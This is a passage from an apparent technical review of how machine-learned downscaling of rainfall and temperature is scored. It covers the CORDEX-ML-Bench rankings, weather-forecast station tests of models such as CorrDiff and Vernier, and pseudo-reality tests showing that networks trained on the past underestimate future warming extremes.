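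Rx1day, as an average of 20 annual maxima, contains little information about a once-in-100-years storm, and it also varies by chance. If the coarse fields leave each year's maximum uncertain by 20 mm (one standard deviation), the 20-year average is uncertain by 20/√20, or 4.5 mm, and even a perfect model would typically show an error of about that size.

Another statistic measures how hard it rains when it rains. The Simple Daily Intensity Index (SDII) counts only wet days, meaning those with at least 1 mm:

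SDII = total rainfall on wet days / number of wet days

On the valleys' storm days, the true rainfall at each site is 80 mm half the time and zero otherwise, so the SDII is 80 mm. The blurred network produces 40 mm every time, so its mean rainfall is right but its SDII is half the true value. The SDII therefore reveals when a model's rain is too frequent and too light, which the mean alone would not show.

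### Spectra and histograms

A spectral score tests for blur across the whole map. It treats the map as a sum of waves of different lengths and measures the variance S(k) at each wavenumber k, which is high for short waves and low for long ones. The radially averaged log-spectral distance (RALSD) compares the two spectra:

RALSD = √[ (1/K) Σ_k (log S_y(k) − log S_ŷ(k))² ]

K is the number of wavenumber bands. RALSD is in decibels, so a tenfold error in variance counts as 10. If a network's output has the right variance in half of the bands and a tenth of the right variance in the others, its RALSD is √(½ · 10²), or 7.1 decibels.

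The spectrum contains no information about position, so a mirror image of the true map, with all the rain on the wrong side of the mountains, would get a perfect score.

Histogram scores compare how often each amount occurs. Let H(b) be the share of values in bin b, for example between 10 and 20 mm. The Perkins Skill Score (PSS) adds up the overlap between the two histograms, and the logarithmic histogram distance (LHD) compares them bin by bin:

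PSS = Σ_b min(H_y(b), H_ŷ(b))

LHD = √[ (1/B) Σ_b (log H_y(b) − log H_ŷ(b))² ]

B is the number of bins. A PSS of 1 is perfect, but a network that never produced the hottest 1% of values could still score 0.99. LHD is more sensitive to rare events because a tenfold error counts the same in a nearly empty bin as in a full one. But the version in CORDEX-ML-Bench skips every bin in which either histogram has ten values or fewer, so a network that never produces more than 150 mm gets no penalty from the bins above that. Both scores also pool all locations, so too much rain on a ridge can cancel too little in a valley.

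Over many storm days, the two kinds of model would score as follows in the two valleys:

| Score | 40 mm in both valleys | 80 mm in one valley, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Error in mean rainfall | 0 | 0 |
| Daily RMSE | 40 mm | 57 mm |
| Rx1day error | 40 mm | 0 |
| SDII error | 40 mm | 0 |
| Histogram overlap (PSS) | 0 | 1 |

Daily error is still worth checking. If someone shuffled the true maps among the days of each year, the mean, Rx1day, SDII and both histogram scores would all be perfect, even though the maps would no longer correspond to the coarse weather on each day. Daily RMSE would reveal the mismatch.

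### How the ranking changes with the score

*Beyond Pointwise Error* (Masquelier and Le Naour, 2026) measured how much the choice of score matters for daily temperature, wind and rainfall over France. The researchers averaged the ERA5 reanalysis from a grid of 61 by 42 cells down to 7 by 9 and tested five methods of restoring the detail, including a U-Net and two modern relatives of the analogue method that blend archived fine maps from days with similar coarse fields.

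The U-Net did best on average error and on two measures of whether local structures were in the right place. The analogue-like methods scored 0.95 to 1.00 on the spectral measure, which is scaled so that the best method gets 1, while the U-Net scored 0.45 to 0.75 and plain interpolation 0.13 to 0.28. The analogue-like methods have an advantage on this measure because they blend real maps, which almost guarantees realistic detail.

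Contrary to the two-valley example, the U-Net also came closest to the true distribution of values. The coarse and true maps came from the same reanalysis, so the U-Net may have had less missing information to fill in than a network that works from large-scale circulation. Blur can therefore damage a map's spectrum without ruining its histogram, so a good histogram score doesn't prove that the map is sharp enough.

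Masquelier and Le Naour note that none of their five scores measures displacement directly, and they suggest the Fractions Skill Score. It compares two maps by the share of cells in each neighbourhood that exceed a rainfall threshold, rather than cell by cell. A storm in the wrong valley counts as correct if the neighbourhood covers both valleys, but as an error if the neighbourhood is smaller. Varying the neighbourhood's size shows the scale at which a map becomes useful.

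### How CORDEX-ML-Bench works

Most papers use their own region, data and scores, so their results are hard to compare. CORDEX-ML-Bench, which Rampal and colleagues published in June 2026, gives everyone the same task. Groups at 13 institutions entered 40 configurations of 21 network designs and simpler methods.

The benchmark covers the European Alps, New Zealand and Southern Africa. In each region, a model must produce daily rainfall and daily maximum temperature on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, each about 10 km wide. The inputs have a resolution of 2°, or roughly 200 km, so one coarse cell covers about 330 fine ones. The input area extends well beyond the target area so that it includes the surrounding weather.

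The benchmark treats regional simulations as the truth. The simulation for the Alps comes from ALADIN, driven by the global model CNRM-CM5, and those for the other two regions come from CCAM, driven by ACCESS-CM2. The benchmark uses perfect predictors so that any mismatch between the global and regional models doesn't affect the measured skill of the downscaling step.

Each group trained its models on 1961–1980 alone and, separately, on those years plus 2080–2099. The groups then received the coarse inputs for the test years, but the organisers withheld the true maps until they had scored the entries. This made it much harder to tune a model to the test. The present-climate scores cover 1981–2000.

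Each generative model supplied five or ten simulations. For the overall ranking, Rampal and colleagues rank the models on six scores for each variable, then average the ranks with equal weight. Rainfall and temperature share three scores: daily RMSE, the error in the long-term mean, and RALSD. The other three are Rx1day, SDII and LHD for rainfall, and TXx, PSS and the year-to-year variability of the annual mean for temperature.

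### Results for 1981–2000

These are the errors of selected models that trained on both past and future years:

| Model | Error | Statistic and region |
|---|---|---|
| Three leading generative models | 0.3–0.9 °C | TXx, all three regions |
| Shallow neural network | 0.93–1.46 °C | TXx, all three regions |
| ResGAN, an adversarial network | 0.59–1.79 °C | TXx, all three regions |
| RCMGEM, a diffusion model | 12.5 mm a day | Rx1day, Southern Africa |
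| Shallow neural network | 75 mm a day | Rx1day, Southern Africa |

For the hottest day of the year, most of the 40 entries had errors below 2 °C in every region, and even the weaker ones reproduced the broad pattern of cool mountains and warm lowlands. ResGAN also got the pattern right but was consistently too warm. Generative models did only slightly better than the others for temperature.

The differences were much larger for rainfall, where generative models were clearly better at reproducing extremes, spatial detail and the distribution of amounts. Rx1day errors varied almost tenfold between models. On the wettest days of the test period, the better generative models placed heavy rain along the Alps and in narrow frontal bands over New Zealand, although the peak was not always in the right place. The shallow network and a decision-tree method produced maps that were too smooth or too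 noisy, and underestimated the heaviest rain.

The shallow network has just two layers, of 25 and 15 units, but its size is probably only part of the reason for its 75 mm error. Its developers also submitted only the mean of its Bernoulli-Gamma distribution for rainfall, which blurs the extremes.

Errors were smallest over the Alps and largest over Southern Africa. Rampal and colleagues suspect this is because much of Southern Africa's rain comes from summer thunderstorms, whose locations are harder to predict from large-scale fields. Differences in how the regional models were set up could also contribute.

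RCMGEM ranked first overall and was the only model to place first or second in every combination of variable, training period and test period.

Low daily error often went with poor climate statistics. For rainfall, a version of CorrDiff from Taiwan and Prithvi-UNet, which adapts a large pretrained weather model, had low RMSE but did poorly on the climate scores, while ResGAN and EnScale had high RMSE but did well on them. A buyer who saw only the daily RMSE for rainfall could easily choose the wrong model. The two-valley example explains how blurring could produce low RMSE and poor climate scores in a deterministic model like Prithvi-UNet, but CorrDiff is generative, so blur in a single best map can't be the whole explanation.

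### What the ranking leaves open

Each group chose how to train its own model, so the ranking reflects training as well as network design. Prithvi-UNet's developers adapted it in only 10 passes through the data, while RCMGEM trained for 260 to 2,000 passes. The RCMGEM team also chose which saved version to submit partly by its spectrum and seasonal bias, which are close to what the benchmark measures. Other groups used the validation loss or stopped after a fixed number of passes.

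The Taiwanese CorrDiff was among the leaders for temperature when trained on past and future years, but among the bottom 20 for rainfall. Most groups took the logarithm of rainfall before training, but this one didn't. That may have hurt its rainfall results, though the benchmark can't separate the effect of this choice from that of the model's design. Rampal and colleagues call for a controlled study that trains one network with different losses and ways of scaling the data.

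Averaging ranks also hides the size of the gaps. Two models could be one rank apart whether their TXx errors differ by 0.01 °C or 1 °C. The scores are more useful than the final rank, especially for someone who cares about only one metric.

The benchmark used no observations, and it didn't score whether an ensemble's spread matches its errors. A good score for 1981–2000 also doesn't guarantee a good one in a warmer climate. For temperature, models trained only on the past often changed rank between the two test periods.

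### The earlier VALUE framework

VALUE, a European network that began in 2012, had already studied how to choose scores for older statistical methods. Maraun, Widmann and colleagues (2015), in *VALUE*, choose scores by starting from the user's problem. In their example of a new hydroelectric dam, average rainfall determines how much power the dam can produce, extreme rainfall determines the risk of overflow, and long dry spells determine whether the reservoir could run empty. If the catchment is large, it also matters whether heavy rain falls on all of it at once. Each of these needs its own statistic. They criticise the common use of the 95th percentile of daily rainfall as a measure of extremes, because about one wet day in 20 is that heavy.

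The network's first large test used observations from 86 European weather stations for 1979–2008, with reanalysis data as input. *Statistical downscaling skill under present climate conditions* (Maraun, Widmann and Gutiérrez, 2018) reports that deterministic regression got mean rainfall right but failed on nearly everything else, and that its rainfall was too smooth in space. Regressions that added random variation did well at single stations, but their maps were too noisy because they drew each station's rain separately. Deep networks trained on squared error also produce rainfall that is too smooth, and those that make a separate random draw for each cell also produce maps that are too noisy.

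Quantile mapping did best overall in that test, partly because many of the scores compare distributions, which the method is fitted to match. It did little to correct spatial patterns. Anyone evaluating a method should therefore give more weight to statistics it was not fitted to match.

VALUE's list of statistics includes the length of wet, dry, hot and cold spells, which the newer CORDEX-ML-Bench does not score. Checking spell lengths would expose the shuffled maps that pass most of CORDEX-ML-Bench's tests. In their task-force paper, Rampal and colleagues say that they kept the first set of scores small so that more groups would adopt it, and that later versions should cover rare extremes, spatial dependence and physical processes.

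The other main difference is that VALUE compared methods with real measurements. This tests realism directly, but the measurements have errors too. In one of the network's studies, the ranking of regional models in some regions and seasons depended on which observational dataset was used as the reference. Another found that a gridded dataset needs about six stations per grid cell to estimate the cell's average well.

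## Downscaling weather forecasts and checking them against observations

It is easier to check whether a learned downscaling model is reliable in weather forecasting than in climate projection, because forecasters can compare its maps with measurements within days and the weather comes from nearly the same climate as the training data. Tests at weather stations show that downscaling improves forecasts of temperature and wind near the ground, but finer resolution does not always make a forecast more accurate.

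### The 2026 heatwave in Korea

Lee (2026), in *Development and Evaluation of a 1.5 km CorrDiff Downscaling System*, adapted CorrDiff, the two-step model first used over Taiwan, to the Korean Peninsula. Each training example paired a coarse map from the ERA5 reanalysis with a 1.5 km map from UM-LDAPS, a regional forecasting system. The 1.5 km maps were analyses, which estimate the weather at one moment by combining observations with a physics model.

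The first step, a regression network, had a lower RMSE than ERA5 for temperature and wind. It also had a higher spatial correlation, which measures whether the high and low values are in the right places. Adding the diffusion step reduced the average bias and made the maps more varied, but raised the RMSE and lowered the correlation. The diffusion step helped most consistently with the hottest 1% of temperatures.

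Lee then gave the system forecasts up to 288 hours (12 days) ahead from AIFS, a learned global model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), without further training or correction. A heatwave in July 2026 was a hard test because such heat can take even a forecasting model to the edge of the climate it was trained on. *Sweltering heat wave to continue through next week* (Park, 2026) reported temperatures of up to 39 °C, a day after Busan had its hottest day in 122 years.

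At 47 stations, CorrDiff detected temperatures of 33 °C or more better than AIFS did, yet it had a higher RMSE and a lower spatial correlation. Lee measured detection with two scores, the probability of detection (POD) and the critical success index (CSI):

POD = hits / (hits + misses)

CSI = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

A downscaled forecast can improve on these scores and get worse on the others, as in this invented example. One afternoon, four stations reach 34 °C and four reach 31 °C. The driving forecast, which is the coarse input to the downscaling model, is 2 °C too cool everywhere. The downscaled forecast is right on average, but it is 3 °C too warm at half the stations in each group and 3 °C too cool at the other half.

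| | Driving forecast | Downscaled forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts where the truth is 34 °C | 32, 32, 32, 32 | 37, 37, 31, 31 |
| Forecasts where the truth is 31 °C | 29, 29, 29, 29 | 34, 34, 28, 28 |
| RMSE | 2 °C | 3 °C |
| Spatial correlation | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| POD for 33 °C | 0% | 50% |
| CSI for 33 °C | 0% | 33% |

The driving forecast has a perfect pattern but never reaches 33 °C, so it misses every hot station. The downscaled forecast catches half of them, but it also produces two false alarms and has larger errors. Something similar may have happened in Korea, where the diffusion step reduced the regression network's tendency to predict too few high temperatures.

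In the example, adding 2 °C to the driving forecast would make it perfect without any downscaling. A downscaled forecast could therefore detect hot days better than the raw forecast just by removing a cold bias. Any such study needs to compare the downscaled forecast with a bias-adjusted one, because only that comparison can show whether the local detail helped. The Korean result also rests on a single heatwave, and the 47 stations shared much of the same weather, so they amount to far fewer than 47 independent tests.

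### ECMWF adds hours as well as kilometres

ECMWF's *Flow matching for spatio-temporal downscaling with Anemoi* (2026) describes a model that adds detail in time as well as space. It takes global maps at about 100 km, one every six hours, and produces hourly maps at about 30 km. With six times as many maps and 11 times as many cells in each, the output has nearly 70 times as many values as the input. The model generates five hourly maps together, so it can learn how the weather changes from one hour to the next.

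ECMWF trained this downscaling model on ERA5 and separately trained a coarse version of its ensemble forecasting model, AIFS ENS, on the same reanalysis. The forecasting model's output therefore has the format the downscaling model takes as input, and ECMWF could connect the two without fine-tuning. Developers could also improve either model separately or replace AIFS ENS with another forecasting model that has compatible output.

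ECMWF illustrated the combination with an animation of wind speed in a 15-day forecast from 1 January 2024. The added detail can look plausible in an animation, but checking whether it is right requires measurements. ECMWF researchers have compared measurements with the output of a related diffusion model, Anemoi-D², which refines forecasts from 100 km to 30 km but does not add intermediate hours.

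Dumont Le Brazidec, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Downscaling weather forecasts from Low- to High-Resolution with Diffusion Models*, trained Anemoi-D² on pairs of coarse and fine physics-based forecasts with the same starting conditions. They used only the first 72 hours of each pair because the two forecasts drift apart after that, and the network might learn to correct large-scale differences instead of learning local detail.

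They tested it on ten-member ensembles from February 2024, up to ten days ahead, at stations in the Northern Hemisphere outside the tropics. For temperature and wind near the ground, the downscaled ensemble had a better CRPS (an error score for ensembles) than its coarse input at every lead time. The downscaled ensemble also had a larger spread than ECMWF's 30 km physics ensemble. Downscaling brought no improvement higher in the atmosphere, so it can't be expected to correct errors in the large-scale forecast.

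Dumont Le Brazidec and colleagues also found that the model at first missed the lowest pressures and strongest winds in the physics ensemble's version of Hurricane Idalia. Further training on very noisy maps largely fixed this. But the physics ensemble was an easy standard to meet, because a 30 km grid can't resolve the core of a hurricane. For Hurricane Hilary, the downscaled pressure fell to about 960 hPa, while the real storm's pressure fell to about 940 hPa.

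### One model for five European forecasts

The largest station test comes from Jua, a weather-modelling company. In *Universal Diffusion-Based Probabilistic Downscaling*, Molinaro, Siegenheim and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model to predict the maps of a 5 km European reanalysis from 25 km ERA5 maps. They then applied it to forecasts from five global models, three learned and two physics-based, and checked the results at about 10,000 stations from July 2024 to June 2025. Learned forecasts become smoother at longer lead times, so the researchers had randomly smoothed the ERA5 inputs during training.

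The RMSE was calculated after averaging 16 downscaled maps. For the learned forecasts, downscaling typically reduced the temperature error by 5–14% at short lead times and by 2–6% towards 90 hours. It reduced the wind error by 3–8%. Forecasts from ECMWF's physics model were harder to improve. The gain for temperature disappeared after about 24 hours, although the gain for wind persisted.

CRPS often improved by 15–30% in the short range. As with R2-D2, much of that improvement can come from comparing an ensemble with a single forecast. The ensemble's spread, which the raw forecasts did not provide, is still useful to someone who needs the odds of a strong gust.

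Downscaling reduced the RMSE of AIFS, one of the five models, in Europe, but a similar method increased it in Korea. Averaging 16 maps may explain part of the difference, because it removes most of the penalty for misplaced detail. The European test also covered a whole year of ordinary weather.

### China's 3 km system and its physics-based rival

*China Regional 3km Downscaling Based on Residual Corrective Diffusion Model* compares CorrDiff with a regional physics forecast, a comparison missing from the European test. The forecast comes from CMA-MESO, the China Meteorological Administration's 3 km regional model. The researchers trained CorrDiff on 11,688 pairs of maps from 2019–2022, with ERA5 as the input and a 3 km Chinese reanalysis as the target. The fine grid has 1,600 by 2,400 cells, about 19 times as many as the Taiwan grid.

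With ERA5 as input, the mean absolute errors for four months of 2023 were:

| Variable | Interpolated ERA5 | U-Net | CorrDiff, one map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature near the ground (°C) | 2.04 | 0.83 | 1.05 |
| Eastward wind near the ground (m/s) | 1.10 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Eastward wind about 5.5 km up (m/s) | 0.89 | 0.72 | 1.06 |

Downscaling helps most near the ground, where terrain matters. At 5.5 km, a single CorrDiff map is less accurate than plain interpolation.

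The researchers then replaced ERA5 as input with real forecasts from two global models, the physics-based CMA-GFS and the learned SFF. They tested forecasts up to 72 hours ahead from seven start dates, three of them during typhoons. For most variables, downscaled SFF had the lowest error, followed by downscaled CMA-GFS and then CMA-MESO. SFF was also more accurate than CMA-GFS before downscaling, and *China Regional 3km Downscaling Based on Residual Corrective Diffusion Model* concludes that errors in the coarse input mainly determine errors in the output. A weather service may therefore gain more from a better global forecast than from a better downscaling network.

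The forecasts came from only seven start dates, and the researchers scored them all against the reanalysis that had supplied the training targets, which favours the networks. Scoring them against weather station observations would remove that advantage.

Forecasts of Typhoon Khanun in the summer of 2023 show why a forecaster should look at individual events. In one forecast, the wind errors were 5.24 m/s for CMA-MESO, 4.82 m/s for CMA-GFS with the U-Net and 2.18 m/s for SFF with the U-Net. SFF with the U-Net produced the blurriest typhoon, but its error was lowest at least partly because SFF placed the storm's centre more accurately.

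For radar echoes from the same typhoon, the researchers used the Fractions Skill Score, which tolerates small errors in position. CMA-MESO, the physics model, was best for the first 9 hours. CorrDiff, with CMA-GFS as input, could beat it between 12 and 36 hours, after which every method's scores fell sharply.

### Weather services that already use it

The Israel Meteorological Service runs CorrDiff operationally at 2.5 km resolution, producing forecasts up to eight times a day. According to NVIDIA, which developed CorrDiff, the service's director reports that it uses 90% less computing time than a conventional physics model and that it was the best of the service's operational models at forecasting six-hour rainfall totals in a recent rainstorm. The rainfall result is encouraging, but one storm is weak evidence, because if four models were equally good, each would still come first in a quarter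 of storms.

Taiwan's National Science and Technology Center for Disaster Reduction has built CorrDiff's predictions into its disaster monitoring site, where forecasters use them to prepare for typhoons. NVIDIA estimates the energy saved at about a gigawatt-hour. So far, the public evidence for operational use is much stronger for computing savings than for forecast skill.

### What station scores can miss

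A forecast for a whole grid cell can differ from a station's measurement at one point in it, even when the forecast is exactly right for the cell. Air typically cools by about 6.5 °C per kilometre of height, so if a station lies at 200 m in a cell with an average height of 600 m, the coarse forecast would be 2.6 °C too cold for the station. A simple height correction removes this error, and a network should have to beat the corrected forecast.

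*Vernier* (Shah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of a gain can come from such corrections. The Vernier model, from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, refines 3 km US forecasts from HRRR, a regional physics model, to 100 m. It first adjusts the forecasts for terrain with simplified physics, then corrects the result with a network trained only on station measurements.

The researchers tested Vernier on data from 2026 at stations in areas excluded from training, as was the year itself. Its ensemble average had a lower mean absolute error than HRRR, by 59% for wind speed, 26% for temperature and 38% for dew point, a measure of humidity. Averaging the 100 m maps back to 3 km hardly changed the errors at the stations, so most of the improvement in average error came from correcting HRRR's errors at scales it already resolves.

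The fine detail mattered for showing how much the weather differs between nearby stations. Averaging the 100 m maps to 3 km removed much of the local contrast in wind and temperature that they had recovered. A grower who wants to know which of two fields will freeze needs that contrast, but losing it would barely change the average error over all stations.

Station scores also don't measure how accurate the forecast is between stations. Two other networks in the same study produced wind maps that were speckled or contained the outlines of surface features. Shah and colleagues limited these flaws in Vernier by penalising fine-scale wind variations much stronger than those in the terrain-adjusted forecast.

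### A procedure for a forecaster

*Partial recovery of meter-scale surface weather* (2026) offers a useful set of rivals for such a test. At stations kept out of training, *Partial recovery of meter-scale surface weather* compares a network with its own coarse input, HRRR, interpolation from nearby stations and a statistical correction of the coarse input. A forecaster could extend this into a trial over at least one season:

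1. Choose the events, thresholds and lead times that matter to users before seeing any results, such as 33 °C two days ahead.
2. Keep some stations and the whole trial period out of training.
3. Score the downscaled forecast against the driving forecast, both raw and after correction for height and bias. This shows whether the network adds anything beyond a simple adjustment.
4. Score it against a regional physics forecast that started at the same time, separately for each lead time.
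5. For each event, count hits, misses and false alarms, and check the differences between nearby stations as well as the average error.
6. Inspect the maps between stations, especially for storms.
7. Count heatwaves and storms as the sample, not stations or hours.

The last step determines how long the trial must run. If two forecasts were equally good, the new one would score better on a single event half the time, but on at least nine out of ten events only about 1% of the time.

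### Why a good forecast record doesn't validate a projection

A weather model starts each forecast from new observations, which keeps its large-scale weather close to reality for several days. A climate model runs freely for decades and develops errors in storm tracks and humidity. A network that downscales AIFS forecasts well may therefore not work as well on climate model output.

Forecast tests can also barely detect errors in a network's response to warming. Suppose a network reproduces only 80% of any warming beyond its training climate. If the climate has warmed by 0.1 °C since the training period, the error is 0.02 °C, far too small to notice at a weather station. In a climate 3 °C warmer, the same flaw makes the projection 0.6 °C too cool. A forecaster who retrains the network on recent weather every year may never encounter the problem.

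## Testing in a climate warmer than the training data

Researchers check whether a network predicts the right amount of future warming by testing it on a simulated future, where they know the answer. In the largest such test, almost every network trained only on the past underestimated warming on the hottest days, and most greatly underestimated the increase in the heaviest rain.

### How a pseudo-reality test works

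A pseudo-reality test treats a regional simulation as if it were the real world. It has five steps:

1. Choose a regional simulation that covers a past and a future period, and average its fields to a coarse grid to make the inputs.
2. Train the model on past years only, and calculate the means and standard deviations for rescaling from those years alone.
3. Hide the fine maps of the future from everyone who trains the model or picks which version to keep.
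4. Give the model the coarse inputs for the future, and for some past years that it hasn't seen.
5. Calculate a statistic M, such as the average temperature of the hottest day of the year (TXx), from the model's maps and from the hidden ones, and compare how much it changes.

The error in the climate-change signal is:

ε = (M̂_future − M̂_past) − (M_future − M_past)

where M̂ comes from the model and M from the simulation. A model that is 1 °C too warm in both periods has an ε of zero, because the subtraction removes any constant bias. For rainfall, researchers usually divide each change by the past value and report a percentage.

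Hernanz, García-Valero and colleagues point out in *A critical view on the suitability of machine learning techniques to downscale*, a 2022 paper from Spain's weather service, that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient. The test also makes sense only for variables that the regional simulation represents realistically. They describe two alternatives. Analysts can hold out the warmest or driest observed years for testing, which uses real measurements but usually covers less change than projections do. They can also compare the downscaled change with the global model's own change, but only as an average over a large area, which hides errors in the local detail.

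### Too little warming on the hottest days

In CORDEX-ML-Bench, Rampal and colleagues tested 40 configurations this way. The models trained on 1961–1980, and the signal is the change from 1981–2000 to 2041–2060. The last row for each statistic shows how much of the true change most models missed.

| | Alps | Southern Africa | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| True change in TXx | 2.27 °C | 2.74 °C | 2.26 °C |
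| Most models, trained on the past only | 1.5–2.0 °C | 1.5–2.0 °C | 1.5–2.0 °C |
| Share missed | 12–34% | 27–45% | 12–34% |
| True change in Rx1day | 7.5% | 18.2% | 18.5% |
| Most models, trained on the past only | 2–8% | 2–8% | 2–8% |
| Share missed | up to 73% | 56–89% | 57–89% |

The models' ranges pool the three regions, so the shares are approximate. The share of TXx warming missed in Southern Africa may be overstated, because Rampal and colleagues also put the TXx shortfall at roughly 0.3 to 0.8 °C depending on the region, which would be at most 29% of the warming there.

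The highest-ranked models underestimated the warming too, although their maps of where it would be strongest were broadly plausible. The underestimate was even larger for 2080–2099.

The groups' other set of models had also trained on 2080–2099, under a high-emission scenario. The middle of the century lies between two climates in their training data, so the task becomes interpolation. Most of these models came within 0.1 to 0.3 °C of the true TXx signal, an error of about 4% to 13%. The main exception was a version of the adversarial network ResGAN, which gave 1.63 °C for the Alps and 1.43 °C for New Zealand and so underestimated the warming by 28% and 37%.

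### Heavy rain improved less

Air holds about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, so the wettest day of the year (Rx1day) becomes wetter in many regions. Some models trained on the past got the direction of this change wrong. Rossby-UNet, a deterministic network, gave a decrease of about 2.5% in both Southern Africa and New Zealand, where the true change was an increase of about 18%. ResGAN-v2 overestimated the increase in Southern Africa, giving 23%.

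Adding future years to the training data raised the average predicted change by about five percentage points. Adding that to the typical range of 2–8% gives 7–13%, still well short of 18%. The typical error in individual cells hardly improved, from 11–27% for the models shown that were trained without future years to 10–22% for those trained with them.

Part of the error in individual cells is due to chance. In the earlier example, a 20-year average of Rx1day was uncertain by 4.5 mm because of chance, so the difference between two such averages is uncertain by 4.5 × √2 = 6.3 mm. For a cell with an Rx1day of 80 mm, that is 8%, about as much as the true average change in the Alps. Averaging over a whole region removes much of this noise, so the regional average better shows whether a model responds correctly.

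Because of this noise, Rampal and colleagues left the climate-change signal out of the overall ranking. Someone choosing a model for future flood risk therefore has to look up the signal separately, since even a top-ranked model can underestimate it.

### Why the temperature rankings changed

For temperature, the models trained only on the past changed places between the two test periods. Some of the best at TXx in 1981–2000 were among the worst in 2041–2060, and the reverse. An invented example with 2.3 °C of true warming shows how this can happen:

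| Model | TXx bias in the past | Share of warming reproduced | TXx bias in the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 °C | 70% | −0.7 °C |
| B | +0.7 °C | 70% | 0.0 °C |
| C | +0.4 °C | 100% | +0.4 °C |

The benchmark's TXx score measures the error in each period separately, so a model can score well because its errors cancel. Model B ranks first in the future period only because its warm bias offsets the warming it misses. Model A, which ranks first in the past period, falls to last in the future. Model C is the only one that gets the warming between the two periods right, but it ranks second in both.

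The reversals largely disappeared once the models had trained on future years. The rainfall ranking was stable with or without that training, probably because the models already differed so much. Errors in Rx1day (rainfall on the wettest day) for Southern Africa ranged from 12.5 to 75 mm across models, while missing a 15% increase in an 80 mm wettest day adds only 12 mm of error.

### Whether longer training explains the improvement

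Adding 2080–2099 also doubled the training data from 20 years to 40, so the improvement could come simply from having more data. Rampal and colleagues expect this to explain only some of it. They argue that if 20 years were too few, the models trained only on the past should also have done worse in 1981–2000, but most models did about equally well in that period with either training set. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because extra data could help more with unfamiliar weather than familiar weather.

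Singh, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Coverage over Density*, held the amount of data fixed. They trained one network design to refine simulations of the western United States from 45 km to 9 km and changed only the choice of years. With a budget of 12 years, for example, they used one of these sets:

- 1980 to 1991
- 1980 to 1985 and 2095 to 2100
- every tenth year from 1980 to 2090

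Each network was tested on 1980–2100 in a different simulation from the same global model, with its own sequence of weather. Networks trained on either set that included future years did better than those trained on the block of early years, and the evenly spread set gave the best results overall. Training on those 12 years gave a daily error only 3% higher for rainfall and 13% higher for temperature than training on all 121 years. The benefit of future years therefore doesn't depend on having more data.

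The network of Singh and colleagues had an easier task than those in CORDEX-ML-Bench, because its inputs included temperature and rainfall near the ground from the 45 km simulation. Several of their networks also represented the longest dry spells and the length of cold spells worse than the coarse input did. Still, the result is a good reason for a group that can run only a few years of fine simulation to spread those years across the century.

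### Why a fitted function fails outside its range

Hernanz and colleagues reduced the problem to one input and one output. They estimated daily maximum temperature at 16,156 points in Spain from the temperature about 1.5 km up. First they split the days of 1980–2016 at random into training and test sets. Then they trained on the 60% of days that were coolest aloft and tested on the warmest 40%. The average root-mean-square errors were:

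| Method | Random split | Trained on cooler days, tested on warmer ones |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 2.58 °C | 3.29 °C |
| Support vector machine | 2.51 °C | 5.52 °C |
| Neural network with ReLU units | 2.51 °C | 6.06 °C |
| Neural network with logistic units | 2.49 °C | 7.66 °C |

The most accurate method in the first test was the least accurate in the second. Inside the training range, all four had fitted nearly the same line, and the data did nothing to determine how each would continue beyond it. The formula of each method determines that instead. A logistic unit computes:

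σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The output of a sigmoid unit rises by 0.23 when its input z goes from 0 to 1, but by only 0.03 when z goes from 3 to 4. A network of these units levels off, so much hotter air aloft hardly changes the temperature it predicts at the ground. A ReLU unit, which computes max(0, z), has no upper limit and continues in a straight line, but the slope of that line depends on the few days at the edge of the training data. In the support vector machine, each training day has less influence on days that differ more from it, so the prediction approaches a constant for days unlike any in the training data.

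A random split and a complete separation are both unrealistic, so Hernanz and colleagues also raised the test inputs by set amounts. When they raised them by half a standard deviation, the error grew by up to 6% for the ReLU network and by up to about 20% for the logistic network and the support vector machine. At two standard deviations, it grew by up to 53% for the ReLU network, 263% for the logistic network and 775% for the support vector machine.

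If the standard deviation of daily temperature is 6 °C, a shift of half a standard deviation is 3 °C, a plausible amount of warming this century, and a shift of two is 12 °C. A ReLU network may therefore lose little average accuracy under realistic warming, but average accuracy over all days is a poor guide to accuracy on the hottest ones. The shifted test also favours methods that extrapolate linearly, because the researchers had no observations for the shifted days and used the linear regression's estimates as the truth.

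Rescaling can cause similar problems. A few groups in CORDEX-ML-Bench rescaled temperature to a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, to match the output range of their network. If training temperatures of −20 to 40 °C are rescaled to 0 to 1 and the last layer can't exceed 1, the network can't produce a temperature above 40 °C.

Rossby-UNet also scales each input relative to the average for the same month, which can put a warmer climate further outside the training range. Suppose temperature aloft has a standard deviation of 8 °C over the whole year but 3 °C within July. Warming of 3 °C moves a July day by 0.4 standard deviations with annual scaling, but by a full standard deviation with monthly scaling. Monthly scaling also makes a warm future May look less like an ordinary past July. This could have contributed to Rossby-UNet's decrease in heavy rain, but the benchmark can't separate the effect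 of scaling from the effects of the network's other features.

Some failures would remain with any formula, because warming can change the relationship the formula is fitted to. On a spring afternoon, melting snow keeps a mountain slope cool even when the air above is warm. Once the snow is gone, the slope is warmer under the same air. In Spain, the errors grew most in some of the main valleys where fog is common, especially in winter. Hernanz and colleagues suggest that fog weakens the link between temperatures aloft and at the ground, so a relationship fitted largely to foggy days would predict hot days poorly.

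### Tests in the Pyrenees, Spain and the rest of Europe

Hernanz Lázaro, Correa and colleagues (2023), in *On the limitations of deep learning for statistical downscaling of climate change*, found the same weakness in hot extremes in a pseudo-reality test around the Pyrenees. A U-Net trained on the present climate reproduced average temperatures well in the simulated future, but its errors in warm extremes reached 5 °C and were larger than those of a linear method. They suggest simple linear methods may be more appropriate for temperature. In the earlier Spanish pseudo-reality test, however, neural networks outperformed linear regression for temperature. Those were dense networks without convolutional layers, so the result may depend on the network design and on whether the score covers extremes.

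*Are Deep Learning Methods Suitable for Downscaling Global Climate Projections?* compares two networks trained on Spanish observations for 1980–2010: a U-Net, which is purely convolutional, and DeepESD, which ends in a linear layer. The two did about equally well on temperature in 2011–2020, but their results differed when they downscaled a high-emission projection from the global model EC-Earth3-Veg. By the end of the century, the U-Net projected up to 1.7 °C less warming in TXx than the global model, while DeepESD projected slightly more.

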